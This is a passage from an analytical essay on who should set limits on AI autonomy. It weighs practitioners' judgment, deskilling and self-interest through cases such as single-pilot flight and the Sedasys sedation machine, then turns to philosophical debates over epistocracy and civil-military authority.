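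Pressure probably makes such checks less likely. Schuler does not report whether the analyst was short of time, but the officers who received the report were fighting a war, and stopping to check its sources could have let the ship escape. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that AI speeds up decisions until commanders must act faster than their experience or normal procedures allow. Keating also cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that up to 10% of its identifications were wrong. A reviewer who approves everything does not lower the error rate.

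The sepsis physicians, by contrast, typically spent less than two minutes on each case, but they were not treating a deteriorating patient, so their performance may overstate how well people check AI in an emergency. Real danger could instead make some people more careful, and the experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. His decision shows that a person can be right to overrule a machine, but not how often people are right when they do so. An officer could also dismiss a true warning by mistake.

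### Losing the skill to check

Practitioners who judge AI well when it arrives may judge it less well later. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with AI, compared with 40.4% without it.

A 2025 study examined how doctors who had become used to the AI performed without it. Before their clinics introduced AI, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, a drop of about a fifth. Sánchez, who reviews both studies, treats the drop as a warning sign, not an established effect. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them, such as different patients, may explain the drop. It also couldn't show how long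 any loss of skill would last.

The benefit is uncertain too. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian study, cites research in everyday practice that casts doubt on the improvement in detection seen in randomised trials. If that research is right, a clinic could lose some skill for little gain in detection.

If doctors do lose skill, a test of human review in the first month will overstate the protection it gives two years later. Doctors may not notice the decline, because they don't see the adenomas they miss.

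### Do other people judge AI better?

Practitioners' mistakes would matter less if other groups made worse ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen.

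Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

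Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and progress was unusually fast during the period, which favours the most optimistic forecasters. In a slow period, the company leaders might have been the least accurate. Most forecasters were also right about some things, including that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Even an excellent record of forecasting general AI progress would be weak evidence that someone can set an autonomy limit in a hospital or a cockpit. Forecasters estimate how well the best AI will do on a test by a certain date. A hospital needs to know how often one system will fail on its own patients, with its own equipment and staff, and how many of those failures someone will catch. An AI system could score 94% on a mathematics test and still misread a scan from an old machine.

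The machine-learning researchers in Todd's comparison expected too little of AI, while those METR asked about its trial of 16 programmers working on familiar code expected far too much. These were different people, so the contrast is only suggestive. But an expert who correctly believed that AI was improving quickly could easily have concluded that it must already be speeding those programmers up.

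General forecasts are more useful for deciding how long a limit should last, because what practitioners know about today's system may not be true of next year's. Judging by Todd's evidence, AI experts predict future progress better than the public does, but their forecasting record is a reason to schedule an early review instead of relying on the dates they predict.

### What to ask practitioners and what to measure

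Practitioners seem to be better at adapting AI's advice than at deciding whether to accept it. In the sepsis experiment, doctors chose a treatment from a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the amount of medication along the other. When the AI recommended a poor treatment, many doctors chose an adjacent one, and these choices were far more likely to be the best available than choices further away. But doctors were about as likely to adopt the AI's exact recommendation when it was poor as when it was good.

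That is a reason to ask doctors to adjust treatments for individual patients, but not to rely on their sense of how often the AI is right. Doctors also know things that should shape how the AI is tested. Sivaraman and colleagues first compared their AI's recommendations with doctors' decisions for 6,928 past patients, and estimated that following the AI's recommendations would have led to better outcomes overall. The advantage disappeared in complicated cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. A regulator who saw only the average could have given the AI too much autonomy in the cases where it was weakest. An intensive care doctor could have said beforehand which patients to count separately.

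Experience with an AI system is a poor substitute for measuring its performance. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system already in clinical use that did badly when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 at telling patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Clinicians had worked with the system every day, but nobody had detected its declining reliability in routine use.

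A trial of AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease provides an example of better evidence. Researchers set the required accuracy in advance and tested the system on 900 patients without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of the patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. A doctor could not have learned the first figure just by using the system, because finding missed cases requires re-examining the patients it clears. The trial's results alone cannot determine whether missing about one case in eight is acceptable, since that depends partly on how many of those patients would otherwise have seen a specialist.

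## Does self-interest make practitioners' judgment less trustworthy?

Practitioners may misjudge an AI system because they know too little about it or because they have something to gain or lose. Self-interest may also lead them to misreport what they think. An airline pilot who argues that every flight needs two pilots is defending both a safety rule and a job. Ignoring everyone with such a stake would leave hardly anyone who knows the job well, and the people who want to automate it have interests too.

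### Interests on both sides

Every interest in the table can give practitioners a reason to welcome autonomy. Some can also give them a reason to resist it, and critics usually suspect practitioners of resisting automation to protect their work.

| Interest | Why a practitioner might want less autonomy | Why a practitioner might want more |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | An airline may need fewer pilots if one can fly the cruise alone | An engineer who can direct several AI agents may be worth more to an employer |
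| Pay | An anaesthetist loses fees if a nurse with a machine can sedate patients | A doctor paid per procedure earns more if patients recover faster |
| Status | A skill that took years to learn may start to look routine | A specialist can hand over dull work and keep the hard cases |
| Legal liability | A doctor may have to answer for the AI's mistake | A doctor may hope that the developer will answer for it |
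| Physical safety | A pilot would die in the same crash as the passengers | A soldier can stay out of range while a machine fights |

Pilots have reason to want a colleague in the next seat both to keep their jobs and to stay alive, so their opposition to flying alone doesn't show which matters more to them. An autonomous weapon, however, may keep soldiers out of danger while its errors fall on civilians, so self-interest could lead soldiers to accept more autonomy than civilians would want. In that case we should be more suspicious of a soldier's approval than of an objection. A soldier who opposes such a weapon may be arguing against their own safety, unless they fear it will mistake them for the enemy.

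Employers often favour autonomy because it saves wages. Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* quotes Joseph Sferra, a hospital executive in Toledo, Ohio, who had overcome staff objections to a machine that sedates patients and dreamed of using it well beyond the unit that had it. Developers want to sell their systems. Employers and developers also have reasons for caution, since a fatal accident could cost an airline or a manufacturer far more than it had gained from autonomy. But the savings arrive every month and the accident may never happen, so a manager who expects to change jobs in three years may give the risk too little weight.

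A survey of American workers by Shao and colleagues gives some evidence of how strongly interests affect what workers say. Wanting AI to do a task had a correlation of −0.22 with fearing job loss and −0.28 with enjoying the task. Both correlations are small. Squaring them shows that fear can account for about 5% of the variation in how much workers wanted AI to do a task, and enjoyment for about 8%, so most of the differences between workers had little to do with either.

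That is mildly reassuring, but the survey measured what workers wanted, not how accurately they judged AI. Workers also gain little by exaggerating in a survey, whereas a union in a dispute may gain a lot. And an average across 104 occupations could hide a few in which fear matters much more.

### What an objection is worth

Suppose a professional body objects to 99% of unsafe systems and to 90% of safe ones. It can tell the difference, but it dislikes nearly everything. The value of its verdict depends on how much more often it gives that verdict when the verdict is right:

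*odds of danger after an objection* = *odds before* × 0.99 / 0.90 = *odds before* × 1.1

*odds of safety after an approval* = *odds before* × 0.10 / 0.01 = *odds before* × 10

If a system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, a practitioner's objection raises the probability of danger only to about 52%, which is of little use. Approval raises the probability of safety to about 91%. Approval is more persuasive here because it is what lawyers call testimony against interest, a statement that harms the speaker's own interests.

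Suppose a developer endorses 99% of its safe systems and 90% of its unsafe ones, and warns against the rest. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a system is safe by only 1.1, while its warning multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by 10.

A group with a strong interest in the outcome might still object more often to unsafe systems than to safe ones. If it objected to 99% of unsafe systems but only 30% of safe ones, its objection would multiply the odds that a system is unsafe by 3.3. An objection from a neutral group that objected to the same share of both would tell us nothing about safety. So proving that a group has an interest doesn't prove that its objections are worthless. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be very hard to find because we would need to know independently which systems were safe.

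The calculation also applies only to a yes or no given without reasons. Practitioners usually give reasons, and if other people can check a reason, its value no longer depends on who gave it.

### Two pilots or one?

Pilots' unions are campaigning against two proposals. Under extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would fly the plane at cruising altitude while the other slept. Under single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on board. European rules currently require two pilots on large passenger aircraft.

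In August 2025 the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) submitted a paper to the UN's aviation body opposing plans to leave one pilot alone at the controls. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* argues that a lone pilot would have more work, tire sooner and have nobody to catch mistakes or take over in a medical emergency. The federations also accuse the proposal's supporters of wanting to cut labour costs. The controllers' opposition is slightly better evidence than the pilots', since controllers don't lose their jobs when an airline drops a pilot, though they may fear that automation will threaten their own jobs next.

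The charge about costs is plausible. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) report in *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations* that supporters cite cost-effectiveness and longer sleep on board, which would permit longer flights. But the unions have an interest too, since a pilots' union is unlikely to welcome a plan to employ fewer pilots. Their opposition alone is therefore weak evidence that the plan is dangerous.

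A three-year study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) provides better evidence. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined what would happen in scenarios such as an engine failing or a passenger falling ill while one pilot slept, and compared the result with a normal two-pilot cockpit. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two sets of experiments in Airbus simulators.

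They found several problems that current cockpits don't solve:

- In an earlier experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No sensor system that the researchers found was as good as a colleague.
- A pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.
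- In the simulator, one lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.
- The lone pilot couldn't leave the seat for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots need the toilet a little over every two hours on average.

Some results were more favourable to the manufacturers. Lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest. But this experiment had only five crews, according to EASA, and the resting pilot was already awake when the fire started.

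The study concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying the proposal is less safe. The researchers could not assess whether the new systems manufacturers planned to install would work, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. It seems fair to hold the missing information against the manufacturers, who want the rule changed and could have supplied it. But the unions' paper quotes the study's conclusion and then adds that the risks are "beyond tolerable levels", which the study did not find.

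Accident records also support the case for a second pilot. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Those aircraft lacked modern automation, and the figures are more relevant to flights with one pilot aboard than to flights where a second pilot is asleep.

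Part of the study's evidence came from a survey in which pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. Many pilots also said that they had fallen asleep or had seen a colleague do so. It isn't clear whether these admissions go against pilots' interests, because they are embarrassing but also strengthen the case for keeping a second pilot awake.

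The researchers consulted both sides. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists pilots' unions, the airlines' association and the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the members of the consultation group. The subject was so sensitive that the project avoided conferences and social media, and only 28 people attended its final event. But the reports are public, so a reader who distrusts the unions can examine the evidence directly.

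Even the threat to jobs is less certain than it looks. According to the study, the proposal is a way to use fewer pilots on long flights, but it would bring no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' duty hours. The unions argue both that the plan is about saving money and that it would raise costs. Both claims could be true if the airlines have miscalculated, but a union has an interest in making each of them.

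EASA has decided to develop systems that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, and to try them first in cockpits with two pilots. This should produce evidence about the technology before anyone's safety or job depends on it. If the systems prove reliable and the unions still make the same objection, it will deserve less weight than it does now.

### A machine that sedated patients

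Sedasys, a machine made by a division of Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. The doctor set the dose. The machine monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. It could reduce the dose or stop the drug by itself, but only a person could increase the dose.

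In the United States, propofol's label reserves the drug for people trained in general anaesthesia. Sedasys, a sedation machine, would have let a nurse give it under the direction of the gastroenterologist doing the examination. Anaesthetists had a lot of money at stake. Their share of outpatient colonoscopies rose from 16.7% to 58.1% between 2006 and 2015, according to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reported that the machine could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 to between $150 and $200. Anaesthetists, whose median salary was $277,000, lobbied against the machine and said that putting someone to sleep was an art (New Pittsburgh Courier, 2015).

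Gastroenterologists had the opposite interest, because the machine would let them use a better sedative without bringing in another specialist. As in Utah, the practitioners did not form a single group.

The main trial, in 2007, involved 1,000 patients at eight sites. Half had Sedasys, and half had the usual combination of a different sedative and an opioid. The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives the results for each procedure. The table combines some of them.

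| Result | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose blood oxygen fell too low | 35 of 496 (7%) | 80 of 504 (16%) |
| Patients who stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds | 179 (36%) | 176 (35%) |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 (2.4%) | 5 (1.0%) |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

Sedasys patients had better oxygen levels, although pauses in breathing were about equally common in both groups. The machine raised the oxygen supply automatically when a patient's level fell, which may explain part of this advantage. Over-deep sedation was more common with Sedasys, but there were so few cases that the difference could be due to chance. No Sedasys patient died or went to hospital as a result.

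Nobody in the trial's comparison group had an anaesthetist, so the trial couldn't show whether the machine was as safe as the people it might replace. The trial also changed both the drug and the method of delivery, so the faster recovery may have been due more to propofol than to the machine.

Both sides could find support in these figures. When the regulator approved the machine, Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) said that the machine "reduces risks associated with oversedation". That may fairly describe the oxygen results, but it omits the finding that more Sedasys patients had been too deeply sedated. The American Society of Anesthesiologists complained that there was too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's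 Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*).

The regulator, which had no fees to protect, took that second concern seriously. Its expert panel voted 8–2 for approval with conditions in 2009, but the agency rejected the machine, partly because of the cases of over-deep sedation. It also asked for a comparison with anaesthetists, which the company said the agency had never mentioned before, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review. In 2013 it approved Sedasys for relatively healthy adults, provided that users had special training and somebody trained in anaesthesia was immediately available. Requiring that person to be available protected patients in a rare emergency and also preserved some work for anaesthetists. Patient safety could justify the requirement even if some people supported it to preserve that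 work.

Results from routine use were encouraging. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) described 2,677 colonoscopies at a hospital in Seattle. Two patients briefly needed a mask to help them breathe, and nobody needed emergency intubation or suffered permanent injury from the sedation. With that many cases, the true rate of permanent injury could still be as high as about 1 in 900. Lin and colleagues had no comparable figures on complications under the old method, and five of them had worked as consultants for the system's maker.

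Lin and colleagues also reported no serious adverse events from sedation. But they defined a serious event to include any breathing or heart problem that led to mask ventilation, so the two patients who needed a mask should have counted. Both recovered quickly, so their cases don't make the machine dangerous. An interested party's evidence is worth reading closely. Because the researchers disclosed their consulting work and reported both cases, a reader can correct the summary without rejecting the study.

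Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in 2016, partly because of poor sales. NCSES's *Case study*, a US government publication, lists the anaesthetists' opposition among the causes of weak demand. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the design. The machine could not deepen sedation by itself, worked too slowly for busy clinics and had approval only for moderate sedation, which left some patients and doctors dissatisfied. The company was also restructuring its device business. The withdrawal is therefore very weak evidence about safety, and it does not prove that the anaesthetists were right or that they drove a good machine off the market.

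Some anaesthetists spoke against their profession's interest. One wrote on the medical site KevinMD (2013) that colleagues were "extremely shortsighted" to think they had to provide all sedation personally. Mahmoud and Mason, who work in anaesthesia departments, credit Sedasys with fewer adverse events than standard sedation. Neither statement deserves the tenfold weight of the earlier example. Someone in a large profession will nearly always dissent, and by 2018 an anaesthetist risked nothing by praising a machine that was off the market. Approval from the society while Sedasys was still a threat would have been much stronger evidence.

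### An interest does not refute an argument

Defenders of practitioners can reply that none of this touches their arguments. If a sleeping pilot needs half an hour to think clearly, the point is as good from a union as it would be from Airbus. The cases above support this reply. The regulator shared the anaesthetists' worry about unconscious patients, and the unions' worries about incapacitation and cross-checking matched problems in the European study. (The unions' 2025 paper came after the study and cites it, so this is not a successful prediction.)

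The reply works best for arguments that other people can check. If an experienced anaesthetist says only that the machine feels unsafe, we have to rely on their judgment, and then the fees matter. Interested parties also choose which true things to mention. The unions' paper quotes the European study on equal safety but leaves out the crews who handled the engine fire equally well. Such a paper could mislead even if every sentence in it were accurate, so it helps to find out what the other side would have included.

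Excluding everyone with an interest would not solve this. For Sedasys, it would have removed the anaesthetists, gastroenterologists, hospital managers and manufacturer, who together knew most about sedating patients with the machine. Excluding only the anaesthetists would have been worse, because it would have left the discussion to people with an interest in approval.

Practitioners' personal stake in the decision can also be a reason to hear them. A pilot who has to sit alone for two and a half hours without a toilet break has a legitimate complaint even if the flight is safe. An anaesthetist who loses income to a machine suffers a real loss, which may justify retraining or introducing the machine more slowly, but doesn't justify telling patients that a safe machine is dangerous. Practitioners who can raise such losses openly have less need to present them as safety problems.

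A regulator can limit the effect of self-interest by asking both sides to set their standards before a trial. Practitioners could state which failures worry them and what result would satisfy them, and the developer could state what result would make it withdraw the system. Both would then find it harder to change their standards after seeing the results. Someone paid by neither side should run the trial, with full access to the system, and compare it with what patients or passengers would otherwise get. For Sedasys, that would have meant including, from the start, a group of patients sedated by anaesthetists.

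## Does knowing best give anyone the right to decide?

Practitioners sometimes misjudge AI, and many have a stake in the outcome. But suppose that neither problem existed, and that soldiers, doctors and pilots really did know better than anyone else how far AI should act alone in their work. It would still be a further question whether they should decide. Philosophers have argued about that question mainly in connection with voting. They call rule by the people who know best epistocracy, and the case for it has the same structure as the case for letting practitioners set autonomy limits:

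1. Some autonomy limits are better than others.
2. Practitioners know better than other people which limits those are.
3. People who know better should have authority over people who know less.

### What makes you boss?

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts the first two steps for politics in general but rejects the third, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, he objected, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He adds in *On Bosses*, also on Cato Unbound, that this question can have a good answer, but "because I know best" isn't one.

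*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) defines authority as the power to impose duties on other people at will. If a chief doctor has authority over how a hospital uses AI, a nurse must follow the chief doctor's rule because the chief doctor made it, sometimes even when the rule is a mistake. Knowledge alone doesn't confer that power, so a nutritionist who knows exactly what you should eat still has no right to make you eat it.

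Estlund argues that even a doctor's right to treat someone comes mainly from the patient's consent, though patients generally do what doctors say. The doctor's expertise is a good reason to consent, but a patient who refuses has not given the doctor any right to go ahead. Most people have never consented to let soldiers or doctors set the rules for AI, so practitioners who claim that power need some other basis for it.

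Under Estlund's test, a justification for authority must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others. But a mistaken view can still qualify, so even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, that would not entitle them to force Catholic law on atheists. Estlund leaves open exactly which views qualify, so the test is hard to apply to close cases.

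Practitioners have trouble passing this test. Estlund argues that educated people may share some other trait that damages their judgment enough to cancel the benefit of their education. Citizens don't have to prove that such a trait exists, only that it is reasonable to suspect one. That suspicion is often easy to support in the case of practitioners. American anaesthetists knew a great deal about sedation, but the Sedasys machine threatened their fees. A patient could accept everything they said about propofol and still reasonably object to letting them decide whether hospitals could use the machine.

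Knowledge still matters. Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace elections with coin flips, which are perfectly fair and much cheaper. People would not accept that, because they expect a procedure to be better than chance at finding good answers. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but it would not if juries ignored the evidence. Similarly, people would have little obligation to obey a procedure for setting limits on AI autonomy in hospitals if nobody involved understood hospitals. This is a strong argument for hearing from practitioners, but the authority would still rest with the procedure rather than with them.

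### A right to competent decisions

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, replies that handing power to people who don't know what they are doing also needs a justification. He imagines a jury that pays no attention during a trial and then convicts the defendant. Enforcing the verdict would be unjust even if the defendant were guilty. Similarly, a physician who chose a drug by reading alphabet soup would wrong the patient even if the drug were the right one.

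Brennan derives a competence principle from such cases. When a decision is forced on people and could seriously affect their lives, competent and morally reasonable people must make it, and they must do so competently and reasonably. He applies this to voters and concludes that they should have to pass an exam. No exam would satisfy every reasonable person, so he accepts for the sake of argument that requiring one would be unjust too. But he considers this a smaller injustice than rule by the ignorant, and compares it with the voting age, which also excludes some capable people. He admits that nobody knows whether exams would improve government, and suggests trying them in one American state first.

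Brennan says this avoids the expert/boss fallacy because it only rules out incompetent people and doesn't put experts in charge. The difference is small in an election, where excluding some voters leaves all the power with the rest, but it is larger for AI autonomy. A legislature that knows too little about intensive care to set a limit on AI there could study the subject, or appoint a panel that includes doctors, statisticians and people who test software, rather than leave the decision to doctors alone.

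The principle also applies to practitioners. Even an excellent surgeon would be a poor choice as the sole approver of an AI if they could not interpret the results of an AI trial.

Brennan's comparison with juries works better for AI than for elections. A government can check whether twelve people on an approval panel have read the evidence. Testing millions of voters would be much harder, and the party in power could use the test to exclude its opponents, a danger Brennan acknowledges. Someone can therefore reject exams for voters and still insist that the officials who approve a medical AI know what they are approving.

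### Would anyone pass Estlund's test?

Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, argues that if a reasonable suspicion of hidden bias is enough to disqualify educated rulers under Estlund's test, it should disqualify the general public too. He thinks the evidence of bias is stronger for the public, and cites Caplan's research on voters' systematic mistakes about economics, such as underestimating the benefits of trade with foreigners, and studies suggesting that racism lost Barack Obama votes in 2008. Under Mulligan's "viability constraint", an objection to one form of government fails if it would rule out every plausible form.

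Estlund anticipated this and answered that democracy has a special status. Everyone loses some votes, but when some people have more votes than others, the rest are formally and permanently under their rule. Mulligan replies, among other things, that if coercion needs a justification, the natural starting point is no government rather than democracy. Another reply is that American agencies already issue rules that bind everyone, and officials may ignore the public's comments on them.

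The second reply matters more here, because agencies set many of the limits on AI. But it seems weaker than Mulligan thinks. Utah's legislature could abolish the AI policy office that overrode the medical board, and voters could replace the legislature. A profession with a permanent right to set its own limits would face no such check. So part of Estlund's answer still holds, at least as an objection to giving practitioners the final say indefinitely.

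Mulligan is more convincing than Estlund about evidence. Estlund allows people to reject rule by the educated because of a bias that nobody can test for or even describe. Anyone could use that objection against any decision-maker, including a legislature or a panel of patients. A critic with a useful objection would point to something specific, such as the anaesthetists' fees or a legislator's ignorance of how hospitals work, and then ask whether the alternative is better.

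### When following an expert helps

Viehoff rejects epistocracy without relying on Estlund's test. He argues that we have reason to obey experts because it compensates for our own weaker judgment, which works only if we can identify the expert more reliably than we can judge the matter ourselves. For example, a duty to obey good doctors doesn't help someone who can't tell which doctors are good.

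Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose that you would choose correctly 60% of the time on your own, and a real expert would do so 90% of the time. You pick a real expert with probability *p*, and otherwise end up with someone who is right with probability *q*. Following your chosen expert is better than judging for yourself if

0.9 × *p* + *q* × (1 − *p*) > 0.6

You need to pick a real expert more than two-thirds of the time if impostors are always wrong, but only a quarter of the time if impostors are right half the time. Viehoff's condition is therefore too strict where a bad choice of expert does little harm. An airline passenger doesn't need to find the best pilot, because almost any licensed pilot will fly the aircraft better than the passenger would.

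The condition is much harder to meet for moral questions. We can judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit and a doctor by whether patients recover, even if we can't do either job ourselves. To judge someone's record on moral questions, we have to use our own moral views. People with different values will therefore pick different experts, and no single expert will have authority over them all.

Viehoff describes a doctor on a plane who tells another passenger how to resuscitate someone. The passenger ought to obey, but only because they already have a duty to help. The doctor needs no special insight into whether that duty exists. Similarly, if citizens had voted to minimise the spread of a disease, a chief scientist might have authority over how to do it.

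This is probably the best philosophical case for giving practitioners authority over AI. A legislature could decide how much harm from automated prescriptions is acceptable, then require everyone to follow the limit that experts believe will meet that standard. But the experts would have to be the people who can best predict the harm, who might be independent testers rather than practitioners, and they would still depend on the legislature to set the standard.

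### The same error rate, two different limits

How often an AI system fails is a technical question, but how many failures are acceptable, and for whose benefit, also depends on values. Collins and Evans make a similar distinction between the technical and political parts of a decision.

Imagine two doctors who have to recommend whether an AI may renew prescriptions without a doctor's review. They trust the same trial and agree on every figure in this hypothetical table.

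| Patients seriously harmed per 100,000 requests | AI acts alone | A doctor reviews each renewal |
|---|---|---|
| By a wrong renewal | 30 | 10 |
| By running out of medicine while waiting | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 35 |

The first doctor counts every harm equally and recommends letting the AI act alone, since the score is 30 for the AI alone and 35 with review. The second thinks harming a patient with a wrong prescription is worse than failing to get the right one to them in time, so counts each wrong renewal as one and a half harms. This changes the scores to 45 for the AI alone and 40 with review, so the second doctor recommends review.

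If each wrong renewal counts as *w* harms, review is better when

30 × *w* > 10 × *w* + 25

which is true whenever *w* is more than 1.25. Neither doctor has made a mistake about medicine or arithmetic, and a larger trial would not settle whether *w* should be 1 or 1.5.

Who is harmed also matters. Suppose the patients who run out of medicine mostly lack a regular doctor, while wrong renewals mostly harm people with several illnesses. A third doctor might give extra weight to people the health system already serves badly, and favour letting the AI act alone. Someone else might give priority to the sickest patients and favour review.

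Practitioners' experience can help with these judgments too. A doctor who has treated many strokes has a better idea than most legislators of how bad a stroke is, which is a reason to listen to doctors about how serious each outcome would be. But people who have had a stroke also know how bad it is, and neither group's experience settles how to trade one patient's risk against another's. Under the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, patients would have a claim here whatever they know.

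Someone also has to decide which failures to count, as in the Seattle study of Sedasys. Publishing the figures separately, as in the table, at least lets other people weight them differently.

### Authority on loan

Doctors, pilots and officers have authority because someone else gave it to them, since expertise alone doesn't create it. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a chain in which the public delegates power to the government, which delegates the use of force to the armed forces. A doctor's authority comes from the law, which licenses the doctor, and from the patient, who agrees to the treatment.

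Expertise helps explain why the public lends this power to some people and not others. Viehoff rejects the idea that people have a duty to obey political rulers because those rulers are experts. He accepts a modest version of the claim that expertise is a reason to put people in posts that already carry authority. A legislature may have good reason to fill a medical board with doctors, but the board's orders bind people because the law gave the board its powers. Viehoff also warns that rules for choosing office-holders can outlast the problems they were designed for. A board that reserved every seat for experienced clinicians might have been well suited to regulating human doctors but be badly equipped to regulate software.

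Delegated authority has limits, and the people who granted it can take it back. A medical licence permits its holder only to practise medicine, and a state can revoke it. Utah's waiver took back part of an exclusive right that the state had given to licensed professionals, and the state was entitled to do so even if the medical board had good reasons for objecting.

Practitioners who claim the right to decide how much autonomy AI should have face a particular difficulty, because permission to do a job does not automatically include permission to decide who or what else may do it. Doctors pass tasks to nurses and trainees, but only within rules about what each may do. Being good at prescribing does not entitle a doctor to let an AI prescribe alone, because that would pass on a power the public has lent the doctor by law. Nor does it entitle a doctor to demand that nobody else be allowed to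 use such an AI, which amounts to claiming control over how the public lends that power.

### The right to be wrong

Political scientists have debated the limits of professional authority most thoroughly in the case of armed forces. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) proposed a division of labour, which Brooks's *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) describes in detail. Civilian leaders decide when to use force and for what purpose. Officers plan and carry out the operations without civilian interference, and in return they stay out of politics. Huntington believed this would make the armed forces both obedient and effective.

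If autonomy limits were purely operational, Huntington's scheme would leave them to officers. But Brooks argues that the line between political and military matters is often unclear. During Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal pressed for many more troops. He later said that the war was the civilian leaders' responsibility, but that as a "technician" he needed the troops to achieve his objectives. The number of troops was in one sense a military detail, but it also determined what kind of war the country would fight. An autonomy limit similarly affects both how fast a unit can fight and how much extra danger civilians face to protect soldiers.

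Peter Feaver, another political scientist, is known for the principle that civilians have a right to be wrong. The *Primer* quotes him as saying that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge." Under this principle, civilians make the final decision because they answer to the public, even though officers may well know best. Proving the civilians mistaken therefore doesn't give an officer the right to decide.

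The right to be wrong doesn't entitle civilians to be careless. A president who ignored every briefing would violate Brennan's competence principle. The right and the principle are compatible if leaders may reach a mistaken conclusion but must first make a serious effort to understand the question. Officers have to help them understand it. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) describes James Golby's argument that officers should worry less about whether to resign in protest and more about whether they gave candid expert advice before the decision. Golby fears that encouraging resignations would make civilians trust officers less and so make the advice less useful.

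*The Right to Be Right* (Feaver, 2011) reports that President George W. Bush's key commanders recommended in late 2006 against the "surge", the plan to send more American troops to Iraq. Deferring to them would have meant no surge, but simply overruling them might have led the generals to revolt and destroy political support for the plan. Feaver concludes that Bush's mixture of deferring and overruling worked better than either would have alone. This is one case, and Feaver worked on Bush's National Security Council staff at the time. Even so, it shows why formal authority may not be enough when a decision depends on the cooperation of the people who know the work.

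In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) looks back on thirty years of American experience and judges that his earlier theory was right enough in principle but perhaps not in practice. He still calls the right to be wrong the main norm for democracies, but he says that it strains military professionalism and that the arrangement depends on norms that build trust.

### Does it carry over to doctors and pilots?

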